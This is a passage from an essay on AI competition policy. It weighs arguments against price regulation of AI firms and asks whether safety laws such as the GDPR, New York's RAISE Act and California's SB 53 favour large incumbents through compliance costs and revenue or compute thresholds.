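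In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue against adopting, for now, other legal scholars' proposals to regulate AI companies' prices, fund public competitors or impose democratic governance. They think competitors can cheaply match a frontier model within about six months, and that a little market power gives companies a reason to innovate. They fear that price controls would reduce quality and eventually raise prices.

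Their argument about followers is persuasive for models that are already on sale, but they deliberately leave out chips and cloud services, where most of the investigations are. They also treat faster innovation as a benefit. If capabilities are already growing faster than safety research, profits that speed up frontier development could be harmful.

### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

A safety law, like the accord's audits, can cost small companies a larger share of their budgets, which protects large companies even if nobody intended that. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is a well-studied example. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect in 2018, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

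The GDPR applies to companies of every size, but recent AI safety laws mostly exempt small ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These duties alone would probably cost a developer less than $20 million a year, but compliance could cost that much if a law also required extensive audits.

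| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no size threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | Nothing |
| $499 million | 4% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026) | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The threshold protects start-ups, but a company that crosses it takes on the full cost of the added duties at once. With a 20% profit margin, a company with $499 million in revenue would have to grow to about $599 million before the extra profit covered that cost. A law could avoid this jump by phasing in the more expensive duties as revenue grows. A frontier developer of that size could afford the cost either way.

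The industry's behaviour is mixed evidence on whether safety rules protect incumbents. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only the largest developers. If safety rules mainly helped the largest companies, we would expect those companies to support such a bill. But a company may still support a rule that it already follows and its rivals don't, so the details of each law matter more than whether the leaders endorse it.

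Exempting small companies also creates a safety risk, because a well-funded lab with no product could build a dangerous model while staying under the revenue threshold. California's SB 53, which uses the same threshold, also applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, so a new lab might reach the frontier without crossing either threshold. Lawmakers could base the rules on dangerous abilities instead, but then small developers would have to pay for tests to find out whether the rules applied to them.
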